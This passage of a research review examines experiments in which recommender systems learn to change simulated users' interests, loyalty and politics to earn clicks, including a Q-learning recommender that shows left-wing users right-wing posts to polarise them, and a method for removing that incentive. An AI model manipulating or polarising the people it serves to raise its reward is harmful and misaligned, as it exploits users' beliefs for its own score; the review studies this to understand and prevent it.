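These tiny changes accumulate. Each further sports story adds about 0.003 × (1 − w²) to the interest in sport, where w is its current value, so the growth slows only as w approaches one. The table shows the result for a type that sees only sports stories. Its fourth column gives the cosine distance, which Krueger and colleagues used to measure change in interests. This is one minus the cosine of the angle between the vector of a type's ten interests at the start and the same vector now. It is zero if the mix of interests has not changed.

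| Sports stories shown to the type | Interest in sport | Interest in each other topic | Cosine distance from start | Chance of clicking on sport (softmax rule) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.316 | 0.316 | 0 | 10.0% |
| 1 | 0.319 | 0.316 | 0.000004 | 10.0% |
| 122 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 13.4% |
| 382 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 19.1% |
| Limit | 1 | 0 | 0.68 | 23.2% |

Cosine distance rises slowly at first. When interest in sport has nearly doubled, the distance has risen less than a tenth of the way to its limit. A small gap between two curves early in a run can therefore reflect a sizeable difference in what users like.

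Unlike interests, loyalty reinforces itself, because a type that gains loyalty visits more often and each visit is another chance to gain loyalty. Serving one type slightly better than the others can therefore be enough for it to eventually crowd them out. Krueger and colleagues measured the change in the mix of users with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the current mix and the initial one. If pᵢ is a type's share of visits now and qᵢ its share at the start, the divergence is the sum over types of pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ). When all types start with equal shares, the divergence is zero at first, 0.51 when one type makes half the visits and the others split the rest equally, and 2.30 when only one type is left.

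### The recommenders

Each recommender is a small neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units. It takes the visitor's type as input and outputs a probability for each article type. It is trained to predict clicks, using stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01. The network chooses the top article by sampling from these probabilities, so if it gives sport a probability of 30%, sport takes the top position about three times in ten.

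Each trial has 20 networks, each in its own copy of the service. All the copies start with the same users, then diverge as different networks act on them. In the baseline trials, the networks train independently. In the PBT trials, the outer loop replaces four of the 20 networks with copies of more accurate ones every 10 steps. Krueger and colleagues left out the usual random changes to hyperparameters, so the outer loop did nothing but this copying. They ran 20 trials of each kind and matched the random seeds, so each PBT trial had a baseline trial with the same seed.

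This design isolates the effect of selection well. The two versions have the same network, loss, users and learning rate, so any difference in their results can only come from copying the more accurate networks over the less accurate ones.

### More accuracy and more drift

PBT raised accuracy faster and to a higher level than the baseline did. Both the mix of users and their interests also moved away from the starting point sooner, and interests moved further overall.

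The user base typically ended up with a single type of user after a few hundred steps. Krueger and colleagues ran the simulation long enough to reach that state to show that the extra drift was not temporary. Once only one type visits, the KL divergence can hardly increase, so PBT can make the user base reach that state sooner but can hardly make the final shift larger. PBT can, however, increase the total change in users' interests.

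The baseline networks, which had ordinary training, also caused plenty of drift. Krueger and colleagues stress that drift is built into the environment. Any recommender in the simulation raises users' interest in whatever it shows. Their finding concerns how fast and how far users drift when selection is added.

Better recommendations might themselves cause more drift. Once a network learns that a user type likes sport, it will show that type sport more often, and the update rule will then increase the type's interest in sport. PBT produces more accurate networks, so it should produce more drift even if selection never favours drift as such. To account for this, Krueger and colleagues plotted both kinds of drift against accuracy and compared PBT and baseline networks at the same accuracy. Above about 60% accuracy, PBT networks caused more drift than equally accurate baseline networks, but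 at low accuracy they caused less.

Krueger and colleagues conclude that only relatively strong performers can pick up on the incentive that PBT reveals. This is possible, but elapsed time could also explain at least part of the pattern. A PBT network reaches a given low accuracy earlier in the run, when its users have had fewer steps to drift. It also reaches high accuracy earlier and stays there, so more of its high-accuracy readings come from late in the run, after drift has built up. The plot averages over all trials, networks and time steps, so it does not separate the two explanations.

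The comparison is also less sharp than in the unit tests, where pursuing the incentive meant a worse immediate result. In the news service, the article a visitor is most likely to click on today is usually also the one that will make the visitor's type more predictable if the recommender keeps showing it. Driving away unpredictable users by showing them articles they dislike would lose clicks now, but Krueger and colleagues do not report how much of the drift happened this way. Extra drift is therefore weaker evidence that a learner is pursuing the incentive than cooperation was in the prisoner's dilemma.

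A cleaner test would keep the selection step but rank the networks on how well they would do if users did not change, as Everitt and colleagues proposed. If the extra drift arose because selection favored networks that changed their users, it should shrink under this ranking. Farquhar and colleagues later reran the simulation with a score of this kind.

### The printed click rule does not fit the reported accuracy

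The highest value in the last column of the table above is 23.2%, which is the highest possible chance of a click on one topic when a user's interest vector has length one and no negative entries. Letting the other nine interests go slightly below zero raises the limit to about 24%. Even a recommender that always showed each user's favourite topic could not exceed this limit, and one that sampled topics from an accurate forecast would do worse. Krueger and colleagues report accuracies above 60%, so the simulation behind their plots cannot have followed the click rule and the normalisation exactly as printed.

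The 2022 rerun by Farquhar and colleagues suggests what happened. They kept the original's notation and set-up, including the numbers of users and articles and the two rates, and the only change they mention is making 10 recommendations in parallel at each step. But in their description, the probability that a user clicks on the recommended article equals the user's interest in its topic, with no softmax. A type with an interest of 0.6 in sport then clicks on a sports story 60% of the time, and a type interested only in sport always does.

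The loyalty rule in the rerun, which raises loyalty by 0.03 only if the user clicks, also fits. With a click probability of W, the average rise is 0.03 × W, the same as the update printed in 2020. The original code therefore most likely used interests as click probabilities, and the softmax in the appendix is probably a mistake. This is not certain, because a negative interest cannot be a probability and neither description covers how the code would handle one.

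The reported speed is also hard to get from the printed equations. In the most favourable case, one type gains the full 0.03 at every visit and the other nine gain nothing. With one visitor per step and all types starting equal, that type would need about 440 steps to reach 90% of visits, or nearly 900 if its interest in what it sees were 0.5. Krueger and colleagues saw the mix of users collapse to one type within "a few hundred" steps, even though several types would usually have been gaining loyalty at once. The code may have processed more visitors per step than the equations imply.

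These mismatches affect the absolute figures. The 60% threshold and the time to collapse come from the code that Krueger and colleagues ran, and the printed equations would give different values. The comparison between PBT and the baseline is more reliable because both versions ran from matched seeds in the same environment, whatever its click rule was.

### Where the result holds

Krueger and colleagues varied the rates at which loyalty and interests change, and found the same qualitative results as long as the initial mix of users was roughly uniform and loyalty changed faster than interests. In the main experiment, the rate for loyalty is ten times the rate for interests. The initial loyalties are drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero with a scale of 0.03, which makes the ten types almost equally common.

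The even start matters because a recommender can gain little by narrowing its audience if one type already makes most of the visits. Krueger and colleagues conjecture that the second condition matters because the two kinds of change disrupt learning to different degrees. A change in who visits leaves a network's predictions correct and only alters how often it needs each one, whereas a change in interests makes some of them wrong, so the network has to relearn them. They suggest that if interests change too fast, the outer loop's target is too unstable for selection to favour networks that benefit from drift. They also caution that the two rates work through different mechanisms and are not directly comparable, so "ten times faster" describes the settings, not how quickly audiences and interests really change relative to each other.

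PBT does not increase drift in every version of the simulation, and the experiment does not show which version is closest to a real news site. Krueger and colleagues call the environment "an extremely crude representation of reality". Its users never tire of a topic, and nothing outside the service affects what they like. Interest in a topic falls only through normalisation, when the recommender shows something else. A real person may well want something different after ten sports stories in a row, and a recommender would gain much less from repetition if the simulation included this.

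### Why context swapping failed

Context swapping had worked in nearly every configuration of the unit tests. In the news simulation, adding it to PBT did not significantly change the rate or extent of the drift. Without PBT, it mainly made the networks learn more slowly.

Krueger and colleagues attribute the slower learning to the copies diverging, so that the best behaviour may differ from one copy to another. For example, users of type 4 might become keen on sport in one copy and on celebrity news in another. A network that moves between the two then receives conflicting training signals about the same type. It observes only the visitor's type, so it cannot distinguish the copies and can only learn a compromise. The number of copies was not the problem, since 20 is more than the interval of 10 steps.

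It does not fully explain the drift that remained under PBT. Farquhar and colleagues add that a network returns to each copy once the rotation is complete, so swapping weakens the incentive but does not remove it. This hardly mattered in the prisoner's dilemma, which has a one-step memory. In the news service, when a network returns after 20 steps, the small changes it made to the users are still there, along with those made by the 19 other networks.

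If PBT makes the networks as similar as it may have made them in the smallest populations of the unit tests, most of them will show type 4 the same topic, and each will move into copies where others have already raised that type's interest in it. Krueger and colleagues did not test this explanation, which predicts that swapping works better when the networks differ more, for example if selection happens less often.

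## The user-tampering experiment, 2021 to 2023: a Q-learning recommender polarises simulated voters

The recommenders in the news simulation got credit for changing their users only through population-based training. Kasirzadeh and Evans instead trained a single learner that gets direct credit for later clicks. Its discount factor is 0.999, so a click on the last of 30 recommendations counts about 97% as much as a click on the first. They circulated a first version in 2021, with their names in the other order, and published the paper in 2023.

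Evans and Kasirzadeh first use a causal influence diagram to argue that reinforcement-learning recommenders can gain by changing their users' opinions, which they call user tampering. In their simulation, the recommender shows left-wing users a run of right-wing posts, which makes them keener on left-wing posts.

### A preference the system cannot observe

The argument starts from the diagram that a Markov decision process suggests. The state is a record of what the system has recommended and how the user responded. The system reads the state and recommends an item, and the state and the item determine the next state. The reward depends on whether the user clicked, which is found by comparing the two states. In this diagram, a recommendation affects the reward only through the record of clicks, and designers want the system to influence that record by recommending things people like.

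Kasirzadeh and Evans use an example to show what the system's records leave out. Alice and Bob, two students, have just joined a platform. It has shown them the same three articles about student politics, and both clicked on all three. Alice clicked because she has a strong interest in politics. Bob has no interest in politics and clicked because his friends appear in the cover photos. The system's records of the two are identical, yet Alice is more likely to click if it next recommends an article about federal politics. The next state therefore depends partly on something outside the record.

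They add this as a hidden variable, θᵀ, which stands for the user's actual interests. It has an arrow into the next state, because interests affect clicks. It also receives an arrow from the previous recommendation, because what people read affects what they go on to care about. The diagram now contains paths such as

recommendation → later interests → later record of clicks → later reward

Under Everitt and colleagues' criterion, a path like this admits an instrumental control incentive on the user's interests. Kasirzadeh and Evans claim that the arrows exist but do not claim to know how strong they are.

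An appendix argues that commercial recommenders built on reinforcement learning can hardly avoid a causal path from recommendations through users' interests to reward. A system can learn how today's recommendation affects later clicks only if its state records how the user responded to earlier recommendations. That record depends on the user's interests, which recommendations affect. A designer could remove the path by giving up long-term planning, but long-term planning is the reason for using reinforcement learning. A reward that does not depend on user behaviour would also remove it, but platforms have commercial reasons not to use one.

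This establishes that the path exists. Kasirzadeh and Evans also infer that the system would gain by tampering, but that inference does not follow, as the two-post example showed. Whether the system would gain depends on how people change, which the diagram does not represent.

### Learnable and exploited

User tampering is "learnable" if the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect the user's interests at some step. Such a goal requires that recommendations can change those interests and that the change raises the expected reward. An arbitrarily capable learner would act on this goal, so learnable tampering is close to what Krueger and colleagues call a revealed incentive.

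A recommender "exploits" user tampering if its policy differs from the one that the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations do not affect interests. Formally, there must be at least one state s_t for which

π(s_t) = a_t and π′(s_t) ≠ a_t

where π is the policy it learned and π′ is the policy from the hypothetical world. Kenton and colleagues' test for agency relies on the same kind of comparison.

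The definition of user tampering includes influence that users may welcome. In one hypothetical case in the appendix, a singer's fans comment heavily on every post. A recommender learns to show posts about the singer to people with no interest in the music, because some of them become fans and then click a great deal. This is user tampering by definition, but many of the new fans would be glad of it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) criticises an earlier proposal for treating any significant change in preference as manipulation, and the same objection applies here. The formal test detects whether a policy takes its influence on users into account, but does not distinguish welcome influence from harmful influence.

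### Why fixes for reward tampering do not carry over

Researchers had already studied a similar-looking problem, reward function tampering, in which an agent changes the function that scores it. Everitt and colleagues, who worked on that problem, had suggested that social manipulation might be an instance of it, since a user's response determines whether a recommender earns its reward.

Kasirzadeh and Evans disagree, because the two problems have different causal structures. In the reward-tampering problem, the score depends on parameters whose intended values the agent cannot affect. But the agent's reward depends on its estimate of those values, which its actions can shift, so it can gain by corrupting its estimate of what its designers want. For example, a household robot that earns points according to its estimate of how tidy its owner likes the kitchen could score well by lowering that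 estimate.

The recommender's scoring rule is fixed, with one point for a click and none otherwise. The user is part of the environment the system acts on, and the user's interests help determine the next state. Changing those interests alters the transitions between states but not the scoring rule, so Kasirzadeh and Evans class user tampering as transition tampering. The interests also have no fixed, intended value outside the system's influence, because recommendations affect them directly.

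The classification matters because three of the four existing remedies for reward tampering assume uninformativity, meaning that the hidden parameters at one step have no causal effect on the state at the next. In a recommender, they do have an effect, through the user's clicks. A designer could satisfy the assumption by deleting all trace of past responses from the state, but then the learner could not connect its recommendations with their results.

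The fourth remedy, the frozen-user design of Everitt and colleagues, does not need this assumption. Kasirzadeh and Evans agree that it removes the incentive but object that it would serve people poorly once their interests changed on their own. Updating the model would require separating changes that the recommender caused from changes that would have happened anyway, which they regard as an open problem.

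### Thirty posts for five kinds of voter

In the simulation, the recommender makes 30 recommendations in a row to one user. Each time, it chooses a post from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. The user clicks with a probability that depends on the source, and a click earns one point. The simulation picks each user at random from five profiles, which start with these click probabilities:

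| User | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

In the simulation, seeing opposing posts makes users more partisan, a rule that Kasirzadeh and Evans took from studies of polarisation on social media. Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, the simulation multiplies that user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts by a factor p, whether or not the user clicks on the post. The same happens in reverse to right-wing users. The factor is drawn from a uniform distribution between 1.01 and 1.10, and click probabilities cannot rise above 0.75. Centrist users have no side to strengthen, so their click probabilities stay fixed.

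The following totals illustrate what this rule is worth. They come from the published rules and are not results that the experiment reported. If the recommender shows the strong-left user nothing but left-wing posts, it can expect 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. If it shows k right-wing posts first and left-wing posts for the rest of the session, it can expect

0.1k + (30 − k) × min(0.4pᵏ, 0.75)

| Right-wing posts shown first | p = 1.02 | p = 1.055 | p = 1.10 |
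|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 3 | 11.8 | 13.0 | 14.7 |
| 7 | 11.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| 11 | 10.5 | 14.8 | 15.4 |

With p at its maximum, seven right-wing posts are enough to bring the user to the cap of 0.75, and total clicks rise by half, to about 18. At the average p, the best number of right-wing posts is 11, which gains 2.8 clicks. At p = 1.02, tampering loses clicks however many right-wing posts the recommender shows. The break-even point is about 1.026, because swapping the first left-wing post for a right-wing one loses 0.3 of a click and adds 0.4(p − 1) of a click to each of the other 29 posts. A little under a fifth of the range of p lies below that point. The recommender therefore has an incentive to tamper with the average user, but that incentive depends on a number that Kasirzadeh and Evans chose.

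They call the polarisation rule highly simplified and the cap arbitrary, and they note that a real recommendation problem is far larger. The rule also makes tampering easier in ways they do not discuss. A user's attachment to their own side can only grow, and nobody leaves the platform, however many unwelcome posts they see.

### Profile, polarise, satisfy

The learner uses Q-learning, which the prisoner's dilemma tests also used, but here it keeps a separate estimate for each action in each state. After every recommendation, it updates the estimate for the action it took:

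Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, α is the learning rate and the maximum is over the actions available in s′. The term with γ counts expected later rewards towards the estimate for the current action, so a right-wing post that earns no click can still get a high estimate if it leads to states in which left-wing posts do well.

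The state consists of six counts, namely how many posts from each source the user has seen and how many of those the user clicked on. It has no entry for the type of user. Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the learner on the five profiles and then ran the finished policy for 10,000 sessions with each of them. With the two left-wing users it behaved as follows:

1. For about the first quarter of the session, it showed centrist and left-wing posts, and the user's clicks gave an indication of their politics.
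2. For about the second quarter, it showed mostly right-wing posts, which these users rarely clicked on.
3. For the second half, it showed mostly left-wing posts, which the users now clicked on more often than they would have at the start.

With right-wing users the policy did the reverse. With the centrist user it had no polarising phase and recommended each source roughly in proportion to the user's initial preferences. The policy also tampered with new users whose profiles were not part of its training, which shows that it could handle unfamiliar click probabilities. These users still followed the same polarisation rule, so the experiment did not test users who change in other ways.

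The polarising phase is about as long as is optimal under the rule. If the learner spends eight posts on profiling, four left-wing and four centrist, and p is 1.055, the best plan for the remaining 22 posts is to show seven right-wing posts and then 15 left-wing ones. This is true for both the strong-left and the moderate-left user, though one right-wing post more or fewer makes almost no difference. Seven posts is about a quarter of the session, as in the experiment.

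This is better evidence that a recommender acted on an incentive than the drift in the news simulation of Krueger and colleagues. That drift could be a by-product of good short-term recommendations. In this experiment, a right-wing post shown to a strong-left user earns a quarter of the clicks that a left-wing post would, so a learner that had identified the user and optimised only for the next click would not choose it.

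It is odd that the recommender showed the centrist a mix of posts. If it could identify this user from the start, showing only centrist posts would produce an expected 12 clicks, while matching the user's preferences, with half centrist posts and a quarter from each side, would produce nine. Some of the mixing must come from sessions in which the centrist's early clicks resembled a partisan's, but the learner may also not have reached the best policy.

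### The comparison that the definition asks for

Under their own definition, Kasirzadeh and Evans can establish that the learner exploits tampering only by comparing its policy with one trained where recommendations cannot change users' interests. They do not report training such a policy, and instead infer exploitation from the pattern of recommendations, mainly the series of right-wing posts in the second quarter.

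Some of those posts may instead be tests of the user's politics. After eight posts, the learner can still be quite unsure about the user. If someone has clicked on two of four left-wing posts, and the five profiles were equally likely at the start, there is still about an 11% chance that the user is right-wing, ignoring the centrist posts. A learner in a world without polarisation might therefore try a few right-wing posts too. It would be unlikely to show seven, since a right-wing user would probably have clicked by then. Most of the phase therefore looks like tampering, but nobody can tell how much without the comparison run.

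The run would be easy to do, because Kasirzadeh and Evans have published their code and setting p to 1 for every user would make recommendations harmless. A second set of ordinary runs would also be necessary, because the definition counts a difference in a single state as exploitation. With six counts and 30 recommendations, there are about 1.6 million states in which the learner still has a choice. Two runs in the same world will almost certainly disagree in some of them by chance, and Kasirzadeh and Evans saw small variations whenever they retrained. A fair test would check whether policies trained with and without polarisation differ more than two policies trained in the same world do.

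A simple baseline recommender collected about as many clicks as the trained learner. It recommended at random for the first ten posts, then showed whichever source had earned the most clicks per post. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this more concerning, because the learner settled on tampering every time they retrained it, even though other policies earned similar rewards without tampering. They concede that the baseline might make a few polarising recommendations by chance.

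The baseline's ten random posts include 3.3 right-wing ones on average, which raises a strong-left user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts from 0.40 to about 0.48. If the baseline then correctly picks the left-wing source, it can expect about 11.7 clicks, compared with 10.0 if the user never changed, so about 1.7 of its clicks come from polarisation. The three-phase schedule of eight, seven and 15 posts would earn about 11.4 clicks from the same user, and the same schedule without the right-wing posts would earn 10.8.

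The baseline benefits from the same effect without planning, because its random phase shows opposing posts to everyone. The similar scores therefore do not show that a harmless policy could have done as well. The gain from deliberate tampering also seems small in this simulation. Once the learner has spent a quarter of the session on profiling, the polarising phase adds about 0.6 of a click for the strong-left user, or 6%.

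### Hidden interests and the convergence guarantee

Kasirzadeh and Evans say their paper reflects current practice better than the earlier experiments, because researchers now build media recommenders with deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the value of each action. But they used ordinary Q-learning, without a network, because it provably converges towards the best policy, whereas a deep version might settle on a good, harmless policy even where tampering would earn more reward. Krueger and colleagues designed their unit tests with the same concern in mind.

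The proof, however, applies to Markov decision processes, in which the current state contains everything that affects what happens next. The same paper's Alice and Bob example does not meet this condition, and neither does the simulation. If a user has seen two left-wing posts and clicked on neither, the chance of a click on a third is 0.4 for the strong-left profile and 0.1 for the strong-right one, but the learner's state is the same for both. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that, apart from a few restrictive cases, there is no proof that methods of this family learn in such environments.

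Kara and Yüksel (2023) restored part of the guarantee in *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments*. They proved that Q-learning still converges if long-run averages settle down, the learner keeps trying every action in every state, and the size of each update shrinks with the number of visits. But it converges to the solution of an averaged problem, which in the voter simulation would blend the five profiles, weighted by how often the learner's exploration brings each one to a given state. The resulting policy is close to the best possible one only under further conditions, which Kasirzadeh and Evans do not check.

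Using a table instead of a network still makes sense. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes* (2026), Q-learning with a linear approximation instead of a table generally fails to converge when the process is not Markov. The exceptions include approximations that divide the states into cells and keep one value per cell, which amounts to a table.

In this simulation, the missing information probably matters little, because the six counts keep most of what a session reveals about a user and lose mainly the order of events. The size of the table may matter more, since it has nearly 4.9 million entries and the learner has to visit each one many times for the theory to apply. Incomplete convergence could explain the odd treatment of the centrist, and perhaps why the learner did no better than the crude baseline. It cannot easily explain the tampering,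 which reappeared each time Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained the learner.

### A deep Q-network in a different world

The closest thing to a replication with deep Q-learning is a master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022), which revisits the voter experiment in a richer simulation. Each user has a single political belief between −1 (far left) and 1 (far right), and the recommender chooses among seven categories of post on the same scale. A post shifts the user's belief in proportion to d(1 − d²), where d is the post's position minus the user's, so posts less than 1 away attract the belief and posts more than 1 away repel it. The shifts are larger for users who have clicked more, and users who see too many posts they don't like may leave.

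The network sees the last 100 recommendations in order, with a mark for each click, so it has more information than six running totals. Sparr trained it under different reward rules and tested each version on 1,000 simulated users for up to 500 posts each:

| Recommender | Clicks per post | Share of users who left |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.17 | 100% |
| Hand-written rule | 0.61 | 20% |
| Network rewarded for any click | 0.60 | 15% |
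| Network rewarded only for clicks on far-left and far-right posts | 0.59 | 18% |
| Network rewarded only for clicks near the centre | 0.51 | 23% |

The hand-written rule samples the categories for 25 posts and then shows the category that got the most clicks. The network that was rewarded one point for any click got no more clicks than this rule, but it lost fewer users. On average, this network showed no far-left or far-right posts and moved beliefs only a little. Users' beliefs clustered around about −0.5 and 0.25, close to where the two political camps had started. The camps ended up slightly further apart on average, but with fewer people at the extremes.

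This does not contradict Kasirzadeh and Evans, because polarised users click more in their simulation, and the thesis has no such incentive. In the thesis, the chance of a click depends on the distance between the post and the user's belief, so an extremist is no more likely to click on extreme posts than a moderate is to click on moderate ones. Making users more extreme therefore gains no clicks, and Sparr expected the network to leave them largely alone. The hand-written rule, which does no planning, also squeezed users into seven narrow bands of belief, so this kind of clustering can arise without tampering.

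The network rewarded only for clicks on extreme posts behaved very differently from the one rewarded for any click. It trained for a million episodes, compared with the other's 150,000 iterations, and drove most users to one end of the scale or the other. It first showed users posts near their own position, which raised their engagement and so made their beliefs easier to move, and then switched to extreme posts. It also showed far-left posts to users who leaned right, which pushes them further right under the repulsion rule. Users in the centre were the hardest to move, and almost half of them left the platform.

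So a deep network can learn to shift opinions over many steps when its designer rewards it for the result. *Coevolution of Opinion Dynamics and Recommendation System* (2024) describes another deep learner that steers simulated opinions, but its reward measures how close they are to a target the designer set. Both rewards include a political outcome, so neither experiment covers the case that concerned Kasirzadeh and Evans, in which the reward counts every click equally and polarised users happen to click more.

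## Removing the incentive and measuring what drift remains, 2022

Users changed in both the news simulation and the voter experiment, but any recommender would have changed them somewhat, because the researchers designed both so that recommendations alter people. To measure how much of the change comes from the manipulation incentive, a researcher has to remove the incentive, keep everything else the same and compare the drift. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in 2022 with the news simulation, using a training objective that gives no credit for reward gained by changing users' preferences.

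### Delicate and stable states

Farquhar and colleagues argue that rewriting an agent's reward, the usual response to bad behaviour, is the wrong way to handle something like a user's political beliefs, because somebody would have to specify which beliefs the system should produce. They call a part of the world delicate if it is both subtle and manipulable. It is subtle if it is hard to specify a reward for. There may be no defensible ranking of its possible values, or the law may forbid anyone to pursue a particular value, as with a trader who deliberately moves a market price. It is manipulable if deliberate influence on it can easily do harm.

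Their method removes the agent's incentive to influence a delicate state, but the agent may still influence it by accident. The method is therefore safe only if the state is stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs might be stable in this way, since most people already think for themselves while others push them in many directions.

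They offer this as a hypothesis, and stability is hard to prove. One innocent behaviour with a bad outcome shows that a state is unstable, but no number of good outcomes proves that it is stable. They also say the hypothesis could fail for recommenders if the posts that most interest a user today happen to be the ones that would radicalise them.

### Scoring an action as if preferences had taken their default course

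The path-specific objective scores an action in two steps. The designer first works out how the delicate state would evolve if the agent took some default action. They then calculate the reward that the candidate action would bring, with all its effects in place except that the delicate state follows the default course. In symbols the agent maximises the expected value of

U_{π, Z_ā, a}

where a is the candidate action, ā is the default action, Z_ā is the delicate state as it would have been under the default, and π is the policy the agent expects to follow afterwards. In the causal diagram, this amounts to deleting every arrow into the later delicate states from the action or from the rest of the world. No directed path then runs from the action through those states to the reward, so by the criterion of Everitt and colleagues the agent has no instrumental control incentive on them.

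In the two-post example, if the default is the bland post, the scores match those of the frozen-user design, 0.9 for the inflammatory post and 1.0 for the bland one. If the default were the inflammatory post, perhaps because the platform already shows it to everyone, the modelled user would be a partisan in either case, and the scores would be 1.2 and 1.3. The bland post scores 0.1 higher with either default because the second click is worth the same whichever post comes first.

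The default matters more when the agent plans several recommendations for a user whose tastes are moving. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate it:

- A policy baseline simulates how preferences would change if a trusted policy chose the recommendations.
- A state baseline applies a rule for how preferences tend to change from one step to the next.
- A fixed intervention assumes that they do not change at all.

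The frozen-user design is the last of these three baselines. Kasirzadeh and Evans objected that it serves people poorly once their interests change. The other two baselines partly answer this objection because they let the modelled user change for reasons unrelated to the agent. But the designer must still estimate how users would have changed, and if that estimate depends on the action being evaluated, the incentive returns.

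### Pushing someone into the river

A toy problem shows how the resulting agent behaves. The agent's goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person, whose position is the delicate state, blocks the short route, and the agent can push them into the river.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | reward 1, episode ends | reward 1, episode ends |
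| Take the short way | nothing happens | reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge | reward 0, person ends up in the river | nothing happens |

A standard agent barges, takes the short way and gets a reward of 10. An agent with the path-specific objective, using a fixed intervention, evaluates its plans as if the person stayed on the path. Under that assumption, barging never opens the short way, so the agent takes the long way and gets a reward of 1. The lower reward is intended, since the premise is that the reward function leaves out something that matters.

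A designer could get the same result by adding a penalty of 11 for barging, which would reduce the standard agent's reward from 10 to −1. This works here because pushing people into rivers is obviously harmful. The path-specific objective is for cases in which nobody can specify such a penalty.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested an agent that acts at random one time in ten. Sometimes it barges by accident, and it then takes the short way because the person is already in the river. It averages 1.43, or 0.9 after the fine. The objective makes the agent indifferent to the person's position, so it has no reason to pull them out or to forgo the shortcut. A recommender trained this way would likewise serve its users' current tastes, including any that its earlier recommendations had created by accident.

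### The news simulation with one path cut

For the main experiment, Farquhar and colleagues reused the simulated news service of Krueger and colleagues, in which users grow more interested in whatever they see and more loyal when they like it. They treated interests as delicate and loyalty as an ordinary part of the state, because they thought a news service should not try to change what people like but may earn their loyalty by serving them well. They ran 100 random seeds for 2,000 steps each, compared with 20 trials in the original.

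They changed only the score that PBT uses to decide which networks to copy. The networks still learned from the actual users' clicks, and this training was already myopic. But PBT now ranked the networks by how well they would do with users whose interests had followed a default course. In the fixed variant, interests stayed as they were at the start of the run. In the policy baseline, they developed as they would have if a recommender had picked topics at random. In the state baseline, each user type's interest in its favourite topic grew slightly at every step.

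All three variants reduced the drift in interests by similar amounts compared with ordinary PBT, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy was comparable. Drift in loyalty hardly changed, as expected from the design, because the new score still counted clicks gained through loyalty. The extra calculation added less than 15% to the training time. Farquhar and colleagues show the reduction in drift as a gap between curves, without giving a number.

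In the original, context swapping made no significant difference to drift under PBT. In the rerun, it slowed drift at first, because it slows learning, but later increased it. Farquhar and colleagues attribute the increase to regularisation, meaning that training on varied data stops a network from fitting the quirks of any one copy. The networks became more accurate, and in this simulation more accurate recommendations move interests further. This pattern may not have been visible in 2020 because the curves were shorter and there were fewer seeds.

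A recommender that chose topics at random and learned nothing also caused some drift. Random stories raise every topic by the same amount on average, and the normalisation then shrinks the largest interest the most. For example, if a user type starts with an interest of 0.60 in sport and 0.27 in each of the other nine topics, 1,000 random stories reduce its interest in sport to about 0.43, at a cosine distance of about 0.02 from the starting interests. The type becomes less specialised, whereas an accurate recommender would have made it more specialised, but both changes increase the cosine distance and are therefore measured as drift.

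### How far the comparison isolates the incentive

If the incentive causes drift, a learner should change its users more when those changes can increase its reward. Testing this requires two groups of learners that differ only in whether they can gain reward this way, and no earlier experiment had such groups. Krueger and colleagues compared networks with and without selection, but these also differed in accuracy. Kasirzadeh and Evans did not train a recommender in a world where tampering was useless. In the rerun, both groups had the same users, networks, learning rule and copying procedure, and only the contents of the score differed. Ordinary PBT caused more drift than PBT without credit for changed interests, at about the same accuracy, and that difference is the best available estimate of what the incentive adds. The drift that remained without that credit must have other causes, mainly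 accurate recommendations in a world where people like whatever they see.

The estimate is still not clean, because replacing real users with modelled ones does more than remove the incentive to change users' interests. The fixed variant, which selects networks on users' starting interests, shows this. Suppose a user type starts out slightly keener on sport than on celebrity news, and some early recommendations happen to make celebrity news its favourite. Ordinary PBT now favours networks that show celebrity news. The fixed variant favours networks that show sport, which pulls the type back towards its starting interests. Measured drift falls because the score rewards this return, rather than being indifferent to changes in users' interests.

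The policy baseline has a different weakness. If random recommendations even out the interests of the modelled users, every topic eventually earns a similar score, and selection has less and less basis for choosing between networks. Weak selection would also reduce drift. A run without PBT would show whether the path-specific versions behaved like selection without an incentive or like hardly any selection, but Farquhar and colleagues do not describe one. The similar accuracy suggests that selection still had some effect, though with ten recommendations at every step the networks may have learned well without it.

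A more precise control would score each network on users whose interests had drifted just as far, but in response to a different population's recommendations. The modelled users would then resemble the real ones, and no network could benefit from changes it had caused. Nobody seems to have run this version.

The unchanged loyalty is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a single type of user took over the audience, as in the original simulation, measured loyalty drift would have reached its maximum whatever the score included. Farquhar and colleagues also left loyalty out of the delicate state, so their agents could still gain by driving away users who were hard to predict, one of the two forms of manipulation that worried Krueger and colleagues. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that whether a habit of visiting a site is as delicate as an opinion is a moral choice, and someone must make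 that choice before using their method.

### Drift in simulations with no incentive to cause it

The remaining drift in the rerun fits separate research on feedback loops, in which a recommender learns from behaviour it has influenced. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) simulated one user and 100 items over 5,000 steps. At each step the recommender showed five items, and the user clicked on each with a probability that rose with their interest in it. Each item had a fixed rate, drawn at random between −0.01 and 0.01. A click added the rate to the user's interest in the item, and a showing without a click subtracted it. Interest in an item with a positive rate therefore reinforced itself, rising if the user tended to click and falling if not.

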